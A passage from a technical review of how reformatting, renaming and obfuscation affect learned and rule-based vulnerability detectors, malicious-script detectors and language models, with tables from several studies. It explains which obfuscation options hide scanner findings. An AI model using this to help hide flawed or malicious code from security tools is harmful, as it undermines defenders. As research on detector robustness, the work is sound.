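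The weight $P(a)$ is an estimate of how natural version $a$ looks, obtained from a language model trained to generate code. They call the balanced accuracy of the averaged predictions "causal accuracy" because the averaging is meant to remove the influence of style and leave only that of the flaw.

ReVeal's causal accuracy is 64.2%, a relative increase of 1% over its score on unchanged code, while LineVul's is 58.7%, a relative decrease of 37%. For most of the detectors, the combined score is close to the reformatting scores and far from the obfuscation scores, so it mostly measures how a detector copes with ordinary code in a different style. For a security team with an obfuscated file, the relevant scores are in the last column of the table, where ReVeal does no better than the standard LineVul.

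The emphasis on style does seem justified for predicting performance on new projects. Imgrund and colleagues also tested three versions of LineVul on functions from Chromium and Debian. The standard version, which depended most on Big-Vul's layout, scored 50%, making it useless on these projects. The pre-tokenised version scored 55%, and the one trained on a single layout scored 64%. They report no such scores for ReVeal or CGIN.

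Reformatting had much less effect on finding the flawed line in a function already known to be vulnerable. LineVul's top-ranked line was correct in 40.3% of cases before reformatting and 35.9% to 38.7% afterwards. ReVeal went from 43.1% to between 43.7% and 44.8%. Picking a line at random would succeed about 27% of the time. The percentages fit a test set of 181 functions, in which case LineVul's largest loss is eight functions. CodeT5+ improved slightly at finding the line, although its accuracy in classifying functions had collapsed, so it apparently gave weight to relevant code even when it misclassified functions.

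### Which of the four transformations did this test?

Imgrund and colleagues did not test whitespace removal on its own, only on code they had already renamed or obfuscated. Scores on the two uglified versions, with and without whitespace, differ by less than one point for ReVeal, CGIN and the standard LineVul, and by 3.5 points for CodeT5+. It is unclear which version CodeT5+ scored higher on, because the label "-Whitespace" seems to mean code without whitespace, but the discussion of the results uses it for the version that kept its whitespace.

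Inlining is probably missing altogether. The discussion of the results mentions inlined functions, but the description of the method doesn't. Big-Vul also stores each function separately, so a tool usually wouldn't have the called function's body, which it needs for inlining.

Their uglifying only loosely resembles what UglifyJS or Terser does. It doesn't rewrite statements into compact forms, and it will usually make names longer instead of shorter. The longer names may have pushed the last lines of some functions past LineVul's input limit.

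The obfuscation is milder than the full obfuscation that JavaScript tools offer. It adds code and disguises numbers, but the description does not mention string encoding, control-flow flattening or virtualisation. ReVeal's performance fell to chance even without these techniques. The experiment therefore covers part of uglifying and part of full obfuscation, but does not test inlining, or whitespace removal on its own.

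### Detectors that read only structure

A 2026 comparison of ten detectors from four architectural families more clearly supports using program structure. It tested them on the Devign, Big-Vul and DiverseVul datasets, applying renaming, dead-code insertion and control-flow restructuring separately and together. Token-based detectors got worse under renaming and under combined changes, while detectors that use only program structure were largely unaffected.

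Renaming can't affect a detector that never receives names, so robustness to renaming follows from the design. It's more surprising that these detectors also withstood structural changes. They may have learned patterns that survive such changes, or they may make little use of the graph's details. Stability means little unless the detector also scores well on the original code, because a detector that gave the same answer for every function would be perfectly stable.

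Dead code raised performance on Devign and lowered it on Big-Vul. This can happen even if dead code affects a detector in exactly the same way on both, because the datasets contain very different shares of vulnerable functions. Suppose dead code makes a detector more suspicious, so that recall rises from 60% to 75% and the share of safe functions that it wrongly flags rises from 30% to 50%:

| Share of functions that are vulnerable | F1 before | F1 after |
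|---|---|---|
| 45%, roughly as in Devign | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 7%, as in Big-Vul | 0.21 | 0.18 |

False alarms matter little when nearly half the functions are vulnerable, but a lot when few are. This is only a possible explanation, but it's a good reason to report recall and false alarms separately.

### The result that favours token-based detectors

Ni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 using the MegaVul dataset. They trained three graph-based detectors and two fine-tuned language models, LineVul and SVulD, and then made four altered copies of the test set: one with all comments removed, one with comments inserted at random (15% as many as the function has lines), one with a line of irrelevant code such as `if(0) {}` inserted, and one with parameters and local variables renamed to `VAR0`, `VAR1` and so on. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the relative change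 in brackets.

| Detector | Original | Comments removed | Comments inserted | Irrelevant line inserted | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (graph) | 0.122 | 0.075 (−38.8%) | 0.075 (−38.3%) | 0.073 (−40.0%) | 0.075 (−38.4%) |
| ReVeal (graph) | 0.125 | 0.099 (−20.7%) | 0.093 (−25.6%) | 0.094 (−24.5%) | 0.097 (−22.0%) |
| IVDetect (graph) | 0.141 | 0.051 (−64.0%) | 0.052 (−63.0%) | 0.055 (−61.2%) | 0.025 (−82.5%) |
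| LineVul (tokens) | 0.195 | 0.196 (+0.6%) | 0.186 (−4.5%) | 0.195 (+0.1%) | 0.183 (−6.3%) |
| SVulD (tokens) | 0.172 | 0.174 (+1.2%) | 0.163 (−5.4%) | 0.179 (+3.8%) | 0.186 (+7.9%) |

Ni and colleagues suggest that the language models are more robust because they are larger and more complex, and because many tokens in code carry little meaning.

The graph-based detectors started from very low scores, which can inflate relative losses, but their absolute losses were also larger, between 0.026 and 0.116, compared with at most 0.012 for LineVul. After the changes, IVDetect's scores are at or below the F1 of about 0.056 that a detector would get by flagging every function, and Devign's are not far above it. This baseline assumes that about 2.9% of the test functions were vulnerable, a share calculated from the published accuracy, recall and precision of Devign, ReVeal, IVDetect and SVulD.

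(LineVul's published accuracy of 0.962 doesn't fit this calculation. With its recall and precision, it should be about 0.86. This may be a misprint, and it doesn't affect F1.)

ChatGPT was also tested, and its F1 changed by up to 14.9% in either direction. Its published recall figures imply a sample with only 24 vulnerable functions, of which it originally detected three, so these changes are very weak evidence about its stability.

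### Why would removing comments change a graph?

The strangest number in the table is Devign's 38.8% loss when comments are removed, because comments normally don't enter its graph. Perhaps this pipeline let some comment text through, but then removing comments and inserting them should have different effects, and Devign's F1 is 0.075 in both cases. It's also 0.075 after renaming and 0.073 after inserting one line. ReVeal's four scores are nearly as close together.

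Four very different changes produced the same loss, so the most likely cause is something they share. All the altered functions had to go through the graph-building software again. My best guess from the scores, which I haven't confirmed, is that this second pass differed from the first. The tool's version or settings might have changed, or the pipeline might have changed how it handled functions that failed to parse. Ni and colleagues say they dropped such functions from the original data, but they don't say what happened to them in the altered copies. They also used their own reimplementation of Devign because its code wasn't public.

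A simple control for this would be to run the unaltered test functions through the second pass as well. If Devign's F1 were again 0.075, the transformations would have had almost no effect on it. Ni and colleagues describe no such control.

The copies with comments removed can serve as a rough substitute, because they went through the second pass and should have kept the same graphs. Compared with those copies, renaming does not reduce Devign's performance, but it reduces ReVeal's by 2%, LineVul's by 7% and IVDetect's by 51%. By this measure, two of the three graph-based detectors look at least as stable as LineVul. Devign's result is weak evidence, since its performance was already low on those copies. IVDetect's extra loss is probably real, and it makes sense because IVDetect takes variable names and statement text as features.

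### Node features, training data or pipeline?

The results for LineVul and ReVeal vary more between experiments than the label "token-based" or "graph-based" can account for:

| Detector | Training data | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | SARD | reformatting | precision and recall fell by at most 1% |
| LineVul | Big-Vul | reformatting | balanced accuracy fell from 93% to about 59% |
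| LineVul | SARD | renaming | precision fell by over 67% |
| LineVul | MegaVul | renaming | F1 fell by 6.3% |
| ReVeal | Big-Vul | renaming, no comments, new layout | balanced accuracy fell from 63.6% to 62.3% |
| ReVeal | MegaVul | renaming | F1 fell by 22.0% |

Training data best explains LineVul's results. LineVul seems to have relied heavily on names in Das and colleagues' SARD experiments and on layout in Big-Vul, and it failed each time the clue it relied on was removed. On MegaVul, its recall and precision imply a balanced accuracy of about 73%, far below the 93% on Big-Vul. It probably found fewer shortcuts in MegaVul, so it had less accuracy to lose. This is partly a guess because nobody reformatted the MegaVul functions.

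Risse (2023) provides more direct evidence that detectors adapt to their training data. Adding transformed code to the training set helped only against the same transformations. When the test set used different ones, performance fell on average by a further 35.7% on one dataset and 97.4% on another. A detector can therefore look robust in one experiment because its training data happened to include the kind of variation being tested. This may also be why *AI Driven Software Security From Static Vulnerability Detection to Adversarially Robust Defense* reports that language-model detectors are highly sensitive to renaming and dead code, while Ni and colleagues found them stable.

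Training data explains ReVeal's results less well. Its starting accuracy was similar in both experiments, at 64% on Big-Vul and, by the same kind of calculation as for LineVul, about 66% on MegaVul. The results disagree partly because the experiments used different metrics. The 22% fall in F1 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 60% to 63%, depending on whether the new mistakes were mostly missed flaws or false alarms. That is a loss of roughly 4 to 6 points, compared with about one point in the experiment by Imgrund and colleagues.

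The rest most likely comes from the pipeline. Imgrund and colleagues built their graphs with Fraunhofer-CPG, and Ni and colleagues used Joern. In the first experiment, reformatting works as the missing control because it sends altered text through the graph builder without changing the program's structure. It moved ReVeal's score by less than 0.2 points. In the second experiment, removing comments should have been just as harmless. Renaming shouldn't have mattered either if that experiment's version of ReVeal replaced names with symbols, as Das and colleagues say the design does.

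Node features best explain why some graph-based detectors are more robust than others. Renaming hurt IVDetect, which uses names, more than it hurt ReVeal, and it had very little effect on the detectors in the 2026 comparison that use only structure.

Structural changes can defeat graph-based detectors regardless of their node features. In *NatGVD*, natural-looking changes to program structure let vulnerable code evade graph-based and graph-aware detectors in up to 53.04% of cases. That figure comes from an attack aimed at these detectors, so it isn't directly comparable with the results for fixed transformations.

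Results are similar for a related task, judging whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. Uhm, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fool Me If You Can*, tested six models for this task using 9,565 variants of 620 programs, produced by eight kinds of semantics-preserving transformation. They conclude that robustness depends heavily on how the code is prepared, the model's architecture and the features it uses.

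A detector's features affect its robustness to block reordering, in which a tool moves a function's blocks around in the file and adjusts the jumps between them so that they still run in the original order. Gemini and Genius, which use the control-flow graph, held up better than BinShot, which doesn't use it and was susceptible. The graph helps here because reordering leaves it intact. The result wouldn't carry over to control-flow flattening, which changes the graph.

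Unlike the other four models, Gemini and Genius also have no limit on input length. BinShot accepts at most 256 tokens and Trex 250. If a transformation adds code, a model without a limit has an advantage unrelated to its use of a graph. Uhm and colleagues therefore cap how much code a transformation may add. The experiments on vulnerability detectors described here have no comparable cap, although LineVul's input length is also limited.

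Isolating the graph's contribution would require an experiment that varies one thing at a time. It could run the same graph network once with source text in its nodes and once with node types only, alongside a token-based detector that receives the same normalised names. All three would need the same training functions, and the unaltered test set would go through every processing step a second time. VulGNN would be a convenient starting point because it already comes in both versions.

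## How do these transformations affect the analysis of real JavaScript?

Most of the experiments on graph-based detectors used C and C++, which developers rarely minify. Developers routinely minify JavaScript, but the largest obfuscation experiments on it tested rule-based vulnerability scanners and learned detectors of malicious or tracking scripts. These tools take the same tokens, trees and graphs as input, so their failures are relevant to learned vulnerability detectors, though there are important differences.

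### How much JavaScript on the web is minified?

In a 2019 study, Skolka and colleagues used a neural network to classify 424,023 distinct scripts from the 100,000 most popular websites. Of these, 38.5% had been minified or obfuscated, but only 0.67% were obfuscated. Scripts that a page loaded from another website were transformed more often (55%) than the site's own (30%).

The true share of transformed scripts was probably higher. In a sample that five JavaScript developers judged by eye, the network had missed 13% of the transformed scripts. The study also left out files above 40 kB, a size that many minified libraries exceed.

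Newer counts are scarce. *Obfuscating Code Vulnerabilities against Static Analysis in JavaScript Code* (Pagano, Pisu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 count by Moog and colleagues, in which 90% of the 10,000 most popular domains used some sort of obfuscation. That is a share of domains, so it can't be compared directly with 0.67%, which is a share of scripts. Skolka and colleagues found about 27 scripts per site. If each had an independent 0.67% chance of being obfuscated, 17% of sites would have at least one. That is still far below 90%, so the 2021 figure probably includes minification. *JSRevealer* (Ren, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) gives per-script results from the same 2021 count, in which over 60% of website scripts used minification, about 6% had obfuscated variable names and about 3% had obfuscated strings.

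These figures are all old. *OBsmith* (2025), which tests JavaScript obfuscators, notes that the language's ecosystem and the popular tools have changed considerably since the early measurements.

JavaScript Obfuscator, the tool that researchers use most, may also be unrepresentative of the web. In 2019, 2,551 of the obfuscated scripts resembled the output of Daft Logic, a free online tool, and only 71 resembled that of JavaScript Obfuscator. Daft Logic packs the whole program into a string that the script unpacks and runs, so a static detector receives almost none of the original code. Skolka and colleagues suggest that JavaScript Obfuscator may be more common in server-side code.

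### Rule-based scanners on obfuscated projects

Pagano and colleagues tested two open-source scanners, Njsscan and Bearer, neither of which is a learned detector. Njsscan searches for hand-written patterns for Node.js, the standard platform for running JavaScript on servers, and Bearer also traces how data moves through a program. The experiment therefore measures how much obfuscation weakens pattern matching, and a trained model could do better or worse.

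The metric is Vulnerability Detection Loss (VDL). If $B$ is the set of findings that a scanner reports on the original project and $O$ is the set it reports after obfuscation, then

$$\mathrm{VDL} = \frac{|B \setminus O|}{|B|} \times 100\%.$$

If a scanner reports 20 findings on the original code and 3 of them after transformation, its VDL is 85%. The metric ignores flaws that the scanner never found. If the project had 100 real flaws and all 20 findings were correct, recall would fall from 20% to 3%. VDL also counts the disappearance of a false alarm as a loss, which matters for ordinary projects, where nobody has confirmed the findings.

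For their tests, Pagano and colleagues transformed 16 deliberately vulnerable Node.js applications and 260 GitHub projects with eight options of JavaScript Obfuscator, alone and in combination. Two options change layout and syntax by putting all the code on one line ("compact") or merging statements ("simplify"). Two hide strings by splitting them or moving them into an array. One flattens control flow, and another inserts dead code. The last two add protective code. "Debug protection" interferes with debuggers, and "self-defending" makes the program hang if someone reformats it.

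Njsscan found nothing in six of the 16 vulnerable applications even before obfuscation. Its median loss of findings was 100% in seven of the other ten, and about 75% and 83% in two more. Bearer found nothing in four of the original applications. In the other twelve, it lost almost no findings in three, all of its findings in three, and generally 75% to 90% in the rest. On Juice Shop, Njsscan lost all its findings and Bearer lost almost none, perhaps because Bearer's findings were in files that the obfuscator didn't process, such as page templates.

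On the GitHub projects, a single option was usually enough to hide most findings:

| Scanner and severity of finding | Median loss with one option |
|---|---|
| Njsscan, errors | 100% for all eight |
| Njsscan, warnings | at or near 100% for most, with more variation for flattening and dead code |
| Bearer, critical, high and low | at or near 100% for all eight |
| Bearer, medium | well below 100%, for example about 75% for flattening and 30% for dead code |

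In the path traversal example, a rule might look for a call to `fs.readFileSync` whose argument comes from a web request. String encoding turns the call into `fs[s(1)](path)`, so the rule no longer matches, although the program still reads the same file. A learned model can add up several weak clues, but a rule either matches or doesn't, which may be why many projects lost either all of their Bearer findings or none.

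The result for "compact" is harder to explain. Removing whitespace leaves the syntax tree unchanged, so a scanner that matches trees should report the same errors, yet Njsscan's median loss on errors was 100% too. The obfuscator may have made other changes by default, such as renaming variables. Or Njsscan may have skipped files with very long lines, or merged several findings on the same line into one. Pagano and colleagues don't say which defaults they turned off or how they matched findings before and after obfuscation. The figures for single options may therefore include the effects of other changes.

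Combining options raised Njsscan's typical loss from about 80% with one option to 93% or 94% with five or more, and Bearer's from 85% to 88%. These figures seem to be averages over projects, which would explain why they are lower than the medians in the table. If the loss is 100% in four projects out of five and zero in the fifth, the median is 100% but the average is 80%. So the abstract's statement that losses often approach 100% fits many individual projects better than the average across all 260.

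Combining obfuscation options hides more findings because each option removes different things a rule may need, such as a function's name, a string or the arrangement of statements. If each option independently hid 80% of findings, two together would hide 96% and three more than 99%. The measured losses are well below that, so findings that survive one option must tend to survive the others.

Losses may level off at five options because any five of the eight must include at least one of string splitting, the string array, debug protection and self-defending. For Njsscan's warnings, each of these four had a median loss at or near 100%, so adding a sixth option changes little.

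Pagano and colleagues left out CodeQL, a more powerful analyser that first turns the program into a database. They also left out SonarQube, because its free edition lacks many of the data-flow rules. Their results therefore don't apply to the strongest rule-based tools. A project can easily avoid the problem for its own code by scanning it before the build step that obfuscates it, as they recommend.

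### Learned detectors of malicious scripts

A malicious script is written to do harm, for instance by stealing card details from a payment form. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of Obfuscation* (2023), Ren, Qiang and colleagues tested four learned detectors of such scripts. The results are dated, since the scripts are from 2015 to 2017 and the detectors predate current language models, but the experiment separates missed scripts from false alarms unusually well.

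Each detector was trained on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign scripts, then tested on other scripts before and after six transformations. CodeBERT, the pretrained model behind LineVul, was also tested with a simple classifier on top. Each cell below gives the share of malicious scripts missed, then the share of benign scripts wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Input | Original | Minified | Flattened | Names and strings obfuscated |
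|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUJO | tokens | 0.3% / 13.5% | 4.7% / 14.3% | 0% / 92.9% | 0% / 100% |
| ZOZZLE | syntax tree with text | 0.6% / 0.6% | 8.0% / 0.7% | 1.2% / 0.8% | 11.7% / 0.8% |
| JAST | syntax tree, node types | 0.2% / 0.2% | 17.4% / 1.3% | 4.4% / 3.4% | 0.1% / 34.5% |
| JSTAP | program dependence graph | 0.5% / 0% | 29.4% / 0% | 10.9% / 0.2% | 20.3% / 1.7% |
| CodeBERT | text | 0.3% / 0.3% | 11.8% / 3.7% | 1.4% / 81.6% | 0.1% / 98.2% |

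Minification mainly made the detectors miss malicious scripts. Obfuscating names and strings instead made CUJO, JAST and CodeBERT flag many more benign scripts. CUJO flagged every script obfuscated this way, so its perfect recall on them does not show that it can distinguish malicious scripts from benign ones.

JSTAP missed more minified malware than any other detector in the table, even though it used the graph. It used short sequences of node types from the graph, so renaming alone should hardly affect it. But minifiers also rewrite statements, which changes those sequences.

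Commercial scanners had similar problems. Ren and colleagues submitted malicious scripts to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines, and selected eight engines that did well on the originals. These engines missed 0.8% of the original scripts on average, 34.2% after minification and 40% to 51% after the other transformations.

### When obfuscation predicts the label

Attackers often obfuscate malicious scripts. *JSRevealer* (Ren and colleagues) cites a 2021 count by Moog and colleagues in which 17% to 21% of malicious scripts had obfuscated strings, compared with about 3% of benign ones. Minification was typical of benign scripts. A model trained on such data can score well by treating obfuscation as a sign that a script is malicious and minification as a sign that it is benign. CUJO, JAST and CodeBERT make roughly the errors that this would produce.

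Ren and colleagues tested the idea directly by training detectors on deliberately biased sets. In one set they obfuscated all the malicious scripts and none of the benign ones, and in the other they did the reverse. JSTAP then classified these shares of the test scripts correctly:

| Scripts obfuscated in training | Benign, original | Benign, obfuscated | Malicious, original | Malicious, obfuscated |
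|---|---|---|---|---|
| malicious only | 100% | 18.6% | 14.0% | 100% |
| benign only | 22.4% | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |

JSTAP had become mostly an obfuscation detector. A test set with the same bias as the training set would have shown 100% accuracy and hidden the problem. The other detectors showed the same pattern to different degrees. CUJO, for example, still recognised 82.6% of the original malicious scripts after training on the set in which only malicious scripts were obfuscated.

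Obfuscating both classes with the same tool removed the bias, and the detectors then did well on code from that tool. But their error rates on code from a different obfuscator were about the same as without any obfuscated training data.

### JSRevealer

The same team built JSRevealer to rely less on such superficial differences. It adds data-dependence edges to a script's syntax tree, splits the tree into paths between leaves, and turns each path into a vector. It sorts the vectors into 21 groups of similar paths and classifies the script by how much weight falls in each group. Its F1 was 99.4% on the original scripts and averaged 84.8% on code from four obfuscators, compared with 61.9% to 66.1% for CUJO, ZOZZLE, JAST and JSTAP.

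Half of the test scripts were malicious, so flagging every script would give an F1 of 66.7%. The four older detectors did no better than that on average, while JSRevealer did clearly better. Its developers chose the number of groups using code from the same four obfuscators, which probably explains part of its lead. But this choice can't have mattered much, because the average F1 varied only from 84.1% to 86.9% across the 70 settings they tried.

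On obfuscated code, JSRevealer's F1 of 84.8% would still be too low for scanning the web. It wrongly flagged 16.2% of benign scripts and missed 15.2% of malicious ones. If one obfuscated script in a hundred were malicious, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

The data-dependence edges improved the detector's accuracy but don't seem to have made it more robust to obfuscation. Average accuracy fell by 14.9 points with the edges, from 99.4% on original code to 84.5% on obfuscated code, and by 8.7 points without them, from 76.1% to 67.4%.

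The results for individual obfuscators fit the earlier findings about node features. JSTAP's F1 stayed at 98.8% on code obfuscated with Jshaman, whose basic version mostly renames variables, but fell to 18.0% on code obfuscated with Jfogs, which restructures function calls to hide their names and arguments. JSRevealer, which keeps some variable names in its paths, lost about five F1 points on Jshaman's output.

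More recent papers on JavaScript obfuscation still treat the problem as unsolved. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes a deobfuscator at Google, lists machine-learning detectors among the tools that obfuscation hinders, but relies on earlier work for this claim.

### Recording behaviour instead of reading code

A detector can avoid much of this by observing what a program does. *Blocking Tracking JavaScript at the Function Granularity* (Amjad, Munir and colleagues, 2024) presents NoT.js, which finds functions that track website visitors. A browser extension records which functions call each other and which send network requests, change the page or access stored data. NoT.js joins these events in a graph for each page. A classifier then labels each function as a tracker or not, using features such as how many functions it leads to and how often it accesses storage.

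Amjad and colleagues obfuscated 15,939 scripts from a tenth of their 10,000 websites, with flattening, dead code, string arrays and meaningless names all enabled. NoT.js's precision fell by 0.8 percentage points, from 94.3% to 93.5%, and its recall by 7.6 points, from 98.0% to 90.4%. These losses are small compared with those of the static detectors, but NoT.js missed nearly 10% of trackers, up from 2%.

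Run-time behaviour changes less than source text because an obfuscator has to preserve what the program does. In the path traversal example, the obfuscated program may store `readFileSync` in an encoded form, but it must decode the name before it can call the function. A recorder then logs the same file access as it would for the original program. Dead code never runs, so it does not appear in the recording. Flattening adds many routes to the control-flow graph, but the recording contains only the route that the program took.

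Some features do change, because decoders and other helper functions add their own calls. Amjad and colleagues report an average change of 2.92% in their five most important features, but they averaged raw differences that are in different units. The average relative change is about 9%, mostly because calls to browser functions rose by a third. The other four features each changed by less than 5%.

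However, a recording covers only code that ran. When Amjad and colleagues visited more pages per site and simulated scrolling and mouse movements, precision fell by 5.9 points even without obfuscation. The problem is worse for vulnerabilities. A tracker usually runs whenever someone opens the page, but the path traversal flaw causes harm only if a request contains `../`. A recording of ordinary requests would give a useful clue by showing that user input reaches a file read, but not whether the program would have rejected a dangerous file name. A vulnerability detector that relies on recordings would need test inputs that trigger the flaw, or an analysis of the program's checks on the input.

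### From malicious scripts to vulnerable code

Learned vulnerability detectors share the basic weakness of the malware detectors, since they too learn whatever separates the two classes in training. However, the malware detectors' bias about obfuscation doesn't carry over. A vulnerability is usually an accident in ordinary code, such as a missing check for `../`, and the programmer wasn't trying to hide it. The repaired version normally has the same author, names and layout. Datasets built from open-source repositories probably contain little obfuscated code in either class, so training on them wouldn't teach a model to associate obfuscation with flaws.

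We can't predict from the malware results which kind of error obfuscation will cause in a vulnerability detector. CUJO and CodeBERT flagged nearly everything because obfuscation resembled the malicious scripts in their training data. If a detector was trained on ordinary source code, obfuscated functions differ from its training data whether or not they have a flaw, so it could either miss flaws or flag safe code.

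Researchers could still introduce the bias by accident. Vulnerable functions are rare, so someone might add obfuscated copies of them to balance a training set, and the model could then learn that obfuscated code is vulnerable. If a JavaScript dataset took its vulnerable functions from source repositories and its safe ones from deployed websites, many of the safe functions would be minified, and a detector could instead learn that minified code is safe.

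## Can large language models and coding agents find vulnerabilities in obfuscated code?

Yes, but they find fewer than they do in the original code. Tian and colleagues tested four coding agents, which are language models with tools for searching files and running code, on 40 JavaScript applications. The agents found 62.5% to 100% of the known flaws in the original programs and about half after standard obfuscation. Li and colleagues mostly tested models without such tools. On average, obfuscation lowered the models' success rates by only one to three percentage points, but a few techniques hid most of the flaws.

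### Fifteen models, twelve versions of each file

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the 19 techniques in their taxonomy to 565 files with known vulnerabilities. The files were 128 Solidity smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), 143 C files, 84 C++ files and 210 Python files, none longer than 500 lines. The team usually combined related techniques, so each file had 12 altered versions.

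Fifteen models from the DeepSeek, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama families then looked for flaws in every version. All of them are old by current standards. Another language model graded each answer on four levels:

1. The answer reports no flaw.
2. It reports only wrong flaws.
3. It reports only the right flaw.
4. It reports the right flaw along with others.

Levels 3 and 4 count as success, so a long list of guesses succeeds if one of them is right. The formal definition requires the right type of flaw, but a later passage also requires the right location, so it is unclear how strictly the grader checked location. The grader, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the 15 models, so it graded its own answers, though Li and colleagues first checked its grading on 100 cases.

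The table shows how often two of the stronger models named the right flaw. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3 is its non-reasoning counterpart.

| Class | Change | R1, Solidity | R1, C++ | R1, C | V3, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | none | 78% | 24% | 29% | 24% |
| Layout | meaningless names | 75% | 18% | 24% | 28% |
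| Layout | comments deleted | 79% | 20% | 35% | 29% |
| Layout | formatting changed | 79% | 23% | 27% | 31% |
| Layout | loops and branches rewritten | 77% | 17% | 20% | 29% |
| Layout | inline assembly | 74% | 10% | 28% | 24% |
| Layout | calls to another language | 80% | 7% | 16% | 19% |
| Data flow | constants and strings disguised | 77% | 17% | 23% | 25% |
| Data flow | variables regrouped or moved | 77% | 18% | 28% | 29% |
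| Data flow | values fetched dynamically | 74% | 20% | 29% | 28% |
| Control flow | opaque predicates | 76% | 17% | 26% | 21% |
| Control flow | flattening | 81% | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| Control flow | virtualisation | 74% | 5% | 5% | 19% |

The effect of obfuscation varies much more within a class of techniques than between classes. On C++, R1's average success rate was 16% after layout changes, 18% after data-flow changes and 15% after control-flow changes. On C, the averages were 25%, 27% and 20%. Flattening and virtualisation are both control-flow techniques, but flattening hardly affected R1, while virtualisation cut its success rate to 5% on both C and C++.

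Flattening adds many false edges to a program's graph, but the real order of the blocks is still in the text. A language model can read `state = 3` and continue at `case 3`, which may be why flattening hurt R1's performance so little.

Many of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. A single file accounts for 1.2 points on C++ and 0.7 on C, and R1's three-point rise on flattened Solidity code amounts to about four contracts.

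### Virtualisation and mixed languages

Across the 15 models, Li and colleagues report obfuscation success rates of about 80% for virtualisation on C and C++, and about 75% for mixing programming languages. These rates are presumably the share of previously identified flaws that the models no longer identified. R1's relative losses under virtualisation, 79% on C++ and 83% on C, fit that reading. Its results for mixed languages vary more. Inline assembly (machine-level instructions inside the C or C++ source) more than halved R1's success rate at identifying flaws on C++ but lowered it by only one point on C. The 75% may therefore be closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

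To find the path traversal flaw in a virtualised version of the running example, a model would have to simulate the interpreter's instructions and recognise that together they read a file. In mixed-language code, the model also has to trace values from one language into another. If the rewritten file only calls a library whose source the model doesn't receive, the model's input may not contain the flaw.

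Rewriting the programs may also have removed some of the flaws. Li and colleagues say they checked every version by hand and corrected the errors, but that meant checking 6,780 programs (565 files in 12 versions each), and they mention no automated tests. In one of Tian and colleagues' experiments, the much newer model GLM-5.3 rewrote JavaScript applications freely in a single pass, and the results passed only 79% of the projects' tests. If GPT-4o made similar mistakes when it turned C files into bytecode, some of the missed flaws no longer existed in the altered programs.

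The models still reported flaws in obfuscated code. DeepSeek-V3 reported at least one flaw in 70% of the original C++ files and in every virtualised one. It may have raised false alarms because the code looked strange, but it may also have found real mistakes in the interpreters. For instance, an interpreter that GPT-4o wrote might fail to check the bounds of its own memory.

### When obfuscation helps detection

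Li and colleagues found that obfuscation often led a model to find a flaw it had missed in the original code. On Solidity, obfuscation turned a success into a failure in 10.7% of all tests and a failure into a success in 8.1%, the highest rates of any language. They conclude that models are most sensitive to obfuscation in Solidity.

But a model can only lose flaws that it found in the first place, and the models found far more in Solidity than in the other languages. Dividing the published rates by the average results on the original files reverses the order:

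| Language | Flaws found in the original files | Share of these lost | Share of missed flaws gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 18% | 19% | −2.6 points |
| C++ | 19% | 48% | 8% | −2.8 points |
| Python | 17% | 44% | 8% | −0.8 points |
| C | 15% | 58% | 8% | −1.3 points |

For C, an altered version hid, on average, more than half of the flaws that a model had found. The net change was only 1.3 points because these losses were largely offset by flaws that the model found only in the altered code.

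Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of misleading cues. If the helper in the running example were called `getSafeName` but didn't clean the input, the name might lead a model to treat the output as safe. Renaming the function would remove that cue. Deleting comments could help in the same way. Without comments, R1's success rate on C rose from 29% to 35%, and V3's on Python rose from 24% to 29%. Qwen2.5-32B, a weaker model, rose from 8% to 15% on C after either renaming or comment removal.

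On Python, GPT-4o's score fell from 27% to 25% when comments were removed and stayed at 27% when the code was reformatted, although Li and colleagues describe consistent improvements for DeepSeek and OpenAI models after these changes.

Some of the changes in the models' answers probably have nothing to do with misleading cues. If a model is nearly undecided about a file, almost any edit could tip its answer in either direction. Li and colleagues removed nearly all the randomness from the models' answers, but this can still happen because every altered version is a new input. Testing small edits that have no bearing on the flaw, such as adding a blank line at the end of the file, would show how often it does.

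A model could also find more flaws in obfuscated code by guessing more. If it names two possible flaws in a file, each with an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 19%. If obfuscation leads it to name four, that chance rises to about 34%, even though the model is no better at analyzing the code.

When Li and colleagues counted any reported flaw as a success, most models did better on obfuscated code than on the originals. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, reported a flaw in 39% of the original C files and in 80% after renaming. Li and colleagues conclude that models can usually still tell that a flaw exists, even if they get its type wrong. But they scored only files with a known flaw, so a model that called every file vulnerable would get 100%. Llama 3.1 8B did call every original C++ file vulnerable. Without safe files in the test, we can't tell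 whether obfuscation made the models better at detecting flaws or only made them report flaws more often.

Li and colleagues also found that models failed more often when obfuscation made the code shorter or simpler than when it made the code more complex. They suggest that simpler code has fewer clues. GPT-4o may also have left out part of the code, including the flaw.

### Model size and reasoning

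Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were the least stable and that size made little difference above that. But only two of the 15 models are that small, and both are 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, so the result may reflect those two models more than their size. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues write that the larger models were often less stable. The disagreement could come from how they count losses, since a weak model has few successes to lose. Qwen2.5-7B identified only 8% of the flaws in the original C files, so it couldn't lose more than eight percentage points.

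They also report that reasoning models did better on the original code but that their performance dropped more under obfuscation, at least in the Qwen and Llama families. The larger drop is plausible because a model that reasons step by step has more steps at which obfuscated code can mislead it.

The published scores don't support the first half of that claim. Six of the reasoning models have a non-reasoning counterpart of the same size, which gives 24 comparisons across the four languages. On the original code, the reasoning model did better in 8 of them, worse in 13 and equally well in 3. On Solidity, for example, Qwen2.5-7B found 48% of the flaws and its reasoning counterpart found 29%. Reasoning helped in some cases, such as on C, where R1 scored 29% and V3 scored 17%.

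### Two agents on forty files

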